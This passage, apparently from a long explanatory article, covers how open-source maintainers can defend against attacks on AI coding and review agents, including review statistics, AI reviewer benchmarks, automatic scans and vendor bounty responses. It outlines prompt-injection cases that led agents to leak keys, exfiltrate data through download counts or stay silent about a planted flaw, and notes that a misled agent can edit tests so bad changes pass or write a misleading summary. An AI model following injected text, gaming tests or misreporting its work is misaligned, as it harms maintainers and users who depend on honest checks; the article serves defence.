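| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
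| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If this increase happened over the same period as the growth in volume, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

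Merge and revert rates stayed nearly flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weak evidence about security. He and colleagues point out that the merge rate is not very informative once review becomes more lenient or automatic. A revert, which undoes an earlier change, usually requires someone to notice a problem. A successful backdoor would therefore look the same in these figures as a good change, since both get merged and stay in the code.

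The study didn't count vulnerabilities, so it can't show that security review got worse. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. The pull requests came from the company's own developers, who had unlimited AI budgets. Open-source maintainers also review strangers' work, usually with fewer people.

Other companies report similar pressure. ArmorCode, a security company, surveyed 200 senior security and technology leaders, and 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their main software security challenge, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). GitHub recorded 7.4 billion commits in September 2026, five times as many as a year earlier, according to El Español's *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura* (2026). One pull request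 can contain many commits, so reviewers' work may not have grown as fast.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. The date library's maintainers could let a spelling correction through after automatic checks, but personally read every change to workflows, instruction files and the lock file. An attacker can use these files to get into later runs, and a hurried reviewer is likely to skip them.

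### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers can fill some of the gap. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ReviewBench, a benchmark based on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that, with a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs and the two models together caught 66.2%.

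GitHub now sells three levels of review based on this work:

| Level | How it works | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four reviewers vote | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three reviewers, and another that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight reviewers across three models, and another that checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 |

GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, but it tested the other two levels on outside projects as well. The differences between the levels' results may therefore partly reflect differences in the code reviewed.

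Voting reduces false alarms, but it can also remove a correct warning that only one reviewer gives. Suppose each of four reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, and Copilot posts a comment only if at least two report it:

P(at least one notices) = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

P(at least two notice) = 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 35%

GitHub's actual threshold may differ, and reviewers that use the same model probably make some of the same mistakes. But any rule that discards a warning from only one reviewer helps an attacker who plants a subtle flaw.

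GitHub's figures don't show how often reviewers catch deliberately planted flaws. GitInject's security module contained one such flaw, which Claude reported only when the attacker's instruction file was absent. One flaw isn't enough to estimate a detection rate for AI or human reviewers. A useful test would hide many flaws in ordinary changes and give reviewers misleading descriptions of those changes, as an attacker would.

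People also have to check what AI reviewers find. In a study by the security company Forescout of networking software, automated analysis took about 10 hours, and researchers spent about 80 more hours validating the results. They confirmed 99 of 312 possible vulnerabilities, Help Net Security reports. Two busy maintainers might not have time to check such a list before the next release.

### Tests and automatic scans

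A coding agent can usually edit the files that define the tests, which makes the tests a less reliable check on its work. In the first leap-year run, the agent corrected a test that contained the same mistake as the code. A misled agent could use the same access to make a bad change pass. The maintainers can run the old tests against the new code and look at each failure. In the leap-year case, one old test would fail because it contained the mistake, so they would still have to decide which version was right.

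GitHub also scans what agents write. Since October 2025 it has checked code from its own Copilot agent in three ways, and in June 2026 it extended these checks to other companies' agents, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026):

- CodeQL, GitHub's rule-based analysis engine, searches the code for patterns that indicate a vulnerability.
- A dependency check compares new packages with GitHub's database of known problems.
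- Secret scanning searches for keys and tokens.

GitHub says these checks had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities by June. It doesn't say how many pull requests they covered or how many problems they missed. The dependency check can catch an old package with a published flaw, but not a malicious package that nobody has reported yet. Secret scanning missed the encoded keys in Guan's attack on Copilot.

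When a scan finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it and describes the result in the pull request. A maintainer should check the scan results directly, because a misled agent may also write a misleading summary.

If a secret has already appeared in public, the owner has to revoke it and, as Cline learned, confirm that it no longer works.

### Approval rules and logs

Branch protection can require another person's approval before a change reaches the main branch. But one person can start an agent and then approve its work as if it were a colleague's. When an automation starts a Copilot task, GitHub attributes the pull request to the person who created the automation, who then can't approve it.

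If one of the date library's maintainers created such an automation, the other would have to approve its changes. A project with only one maintainer couldn't meet that requirement without outside help. The second person could also approve the code without reading it. If a project lets a review agent's approval count, the same text from a stranger could mislead both the agent that writes the change and the agent that approves it.

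Branch protection also fails if an attacker can forge the test results it requires, as in the wfx-loot campaign.

After an attack, maintainers can use logs to see that a triage agent ran a shell command, and from that work out what to investigate and which keys to replace. Logs are less useful if nobody reads them or if the attacker can delete them, as happened in wfx-loot. Maintainers can guard against deletion by keeping a copy that the repository token cannot access.

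Some attacks steal data while leaving little evidence in logs. According to Help Net Security, Meged says the last of his attacks on Claude Code involved "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". The attack sent the stolen data out through public download counts. A log of the pages the agent fetched might have recorded the requests, but each would have looked like an ordinary visit to an approved site.

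### Scanning the code that builds agents

Developers can also look for dangerous designs before they deploy an agent. In July 2026 GitHub added a CodeQL rule that finds places where a user's text can reach a model's system prompt, the general instructions a developer gives the model. According to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026), the rule works on JavaScript and TypeScript. It traces text through the program, much as older rules trace a visitor's input into a database command.

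On 28 October 2026 GitHub released a broader scan for AI applications as a public preview. It uses a language model to examine pull requests, so it doesn't depend on a set of rules for each programming language. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub tratta gli agenti AI come software vulnerabile* lists three kinds of risk it looks for:

- untrusted content that could reach a model with access to tools or data, which allows indirect prompt injection
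- flows that could expose sensitive information
- excessive agency

Suppose the date library's maintainers write their own triage program. One pull request sends the text of each new issue to a model, and another gives that model a tool for publishing releases. Each change may look reasonable alone, but together they could let someone trigger a release by writing an issue. The scan is meant to detect this combination, which an ordinary test of the labels would miss.

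The scan requires a GitHub Advanced Security licence and a separate setting, and it isn't available on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves. It also skips pull requests from forks and from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Its findings are advisory, so a maintainer can merge a change without acting on them. According to IlSoftware.it, people still have to judge how serious each finding is.

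GitHub doesn't appear to have published an accuracy figure for this scan. In an internal test of its more general AI detections, more than 80% of developers' feedback was positive, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request* (2026). That result doesn't apply directly to the new scan, and feedback on findings can't reveal vulnerabilities the tool never reported.

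The names are easy to confuse. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) announced another product on the same day, which scans whole repositories for vulnerabilities. A third, described in GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, checks changes in languages that CodeQL doesn't cover. It uses its own prompts and doesn't load CLAUDE.md or similar files as instructions, which should protect it from the attack that silenced Claude's review. But it skips forks, so it never examines most pull requests from strangers.

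### What vendors paid for Comment and Control

When researchers find a flaw in an agent, the vendor has to decide whether to treat it as a vulnerability. All three vendors targeted in Guan's Comment and Control attacks paid small bounties. According to the copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, Anthropic raised its severity score for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and then paid $100. Techzine reports that Google paid $1,337 and GitHub $500.

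GitHub called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation". Anthropic said its review tool wasn't designed to withstand prompt injection. These positions have some merit, because no vendor can promise that a model will never follow a stranger's instructions. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, vendors would be unable to fully fix some of the vulnerabilities reported to them.

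Guan's objection that his attack bypassed Copilot's own credential filter is stronger, because a vendor can fix a filter or isolate a process without making the model immune to injection. Anthropic's defence is also less convincing for a tool built to read pull requests, since many projects receive them from strangers. A warning in the documentation helps only maintainers who read it and limit the tool accordingly.

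Meged objects to how bounties divide a problem into separate bugs. Anthropic paid him after each round of his attacks on Claude Code, and he says the company treated him well. But he told Help Net Security that paying for each bypass "creates a perverse signal" that the problem is solved, even though the underlying weakness remains. He prefers the response from Google, which described the problem as one of design by calling its fix an update to the "trust model".

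A vendor still has reason to fix each vulnerability quickly, because a redesign takes longer and can break existing workflows. The vendor can pay a bounty for the specific finding while still working on the shared cause.

### Fixes that don't reach every project

The label a vendor chooses also affects who hears about a flaw. A flaw labelled a vulnerability usually gets a security advisory and often a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. Security tools can use these records to warn people who run an affected version. The flaw that let Claude Code leak data through download counts has a CVE number and a listed fixed version. Techzine's account of Comment and Control gives a severity score but no CVE number, and GitHub reportedly responded to GitLost by changing its documentation without issuing an advisory.

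Documentation reaches new users more easily than existing ones, who have little reason to reread the instructions after setting up an agent. This matters most for projects that pin an exact version of an agent. Pinning protects them if an attacker takes over a later release, but it also keeps old flaws in place. Without an advisory, a project's maintainers may not know that they need to update.

Even an updated agent can run in an unsafe workflow. After the vendors fixed the flaws Novee reported, Novee said more than 100 public repositories had similar configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

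If the date library's maintainers pin their agents, they need to check for new releases regularly and read what changed, even when no advisory appears. They also have to compare their workflow files with the vendor's current example, because a new version of the agent won't remove a shell or a write token that an old file still grants.
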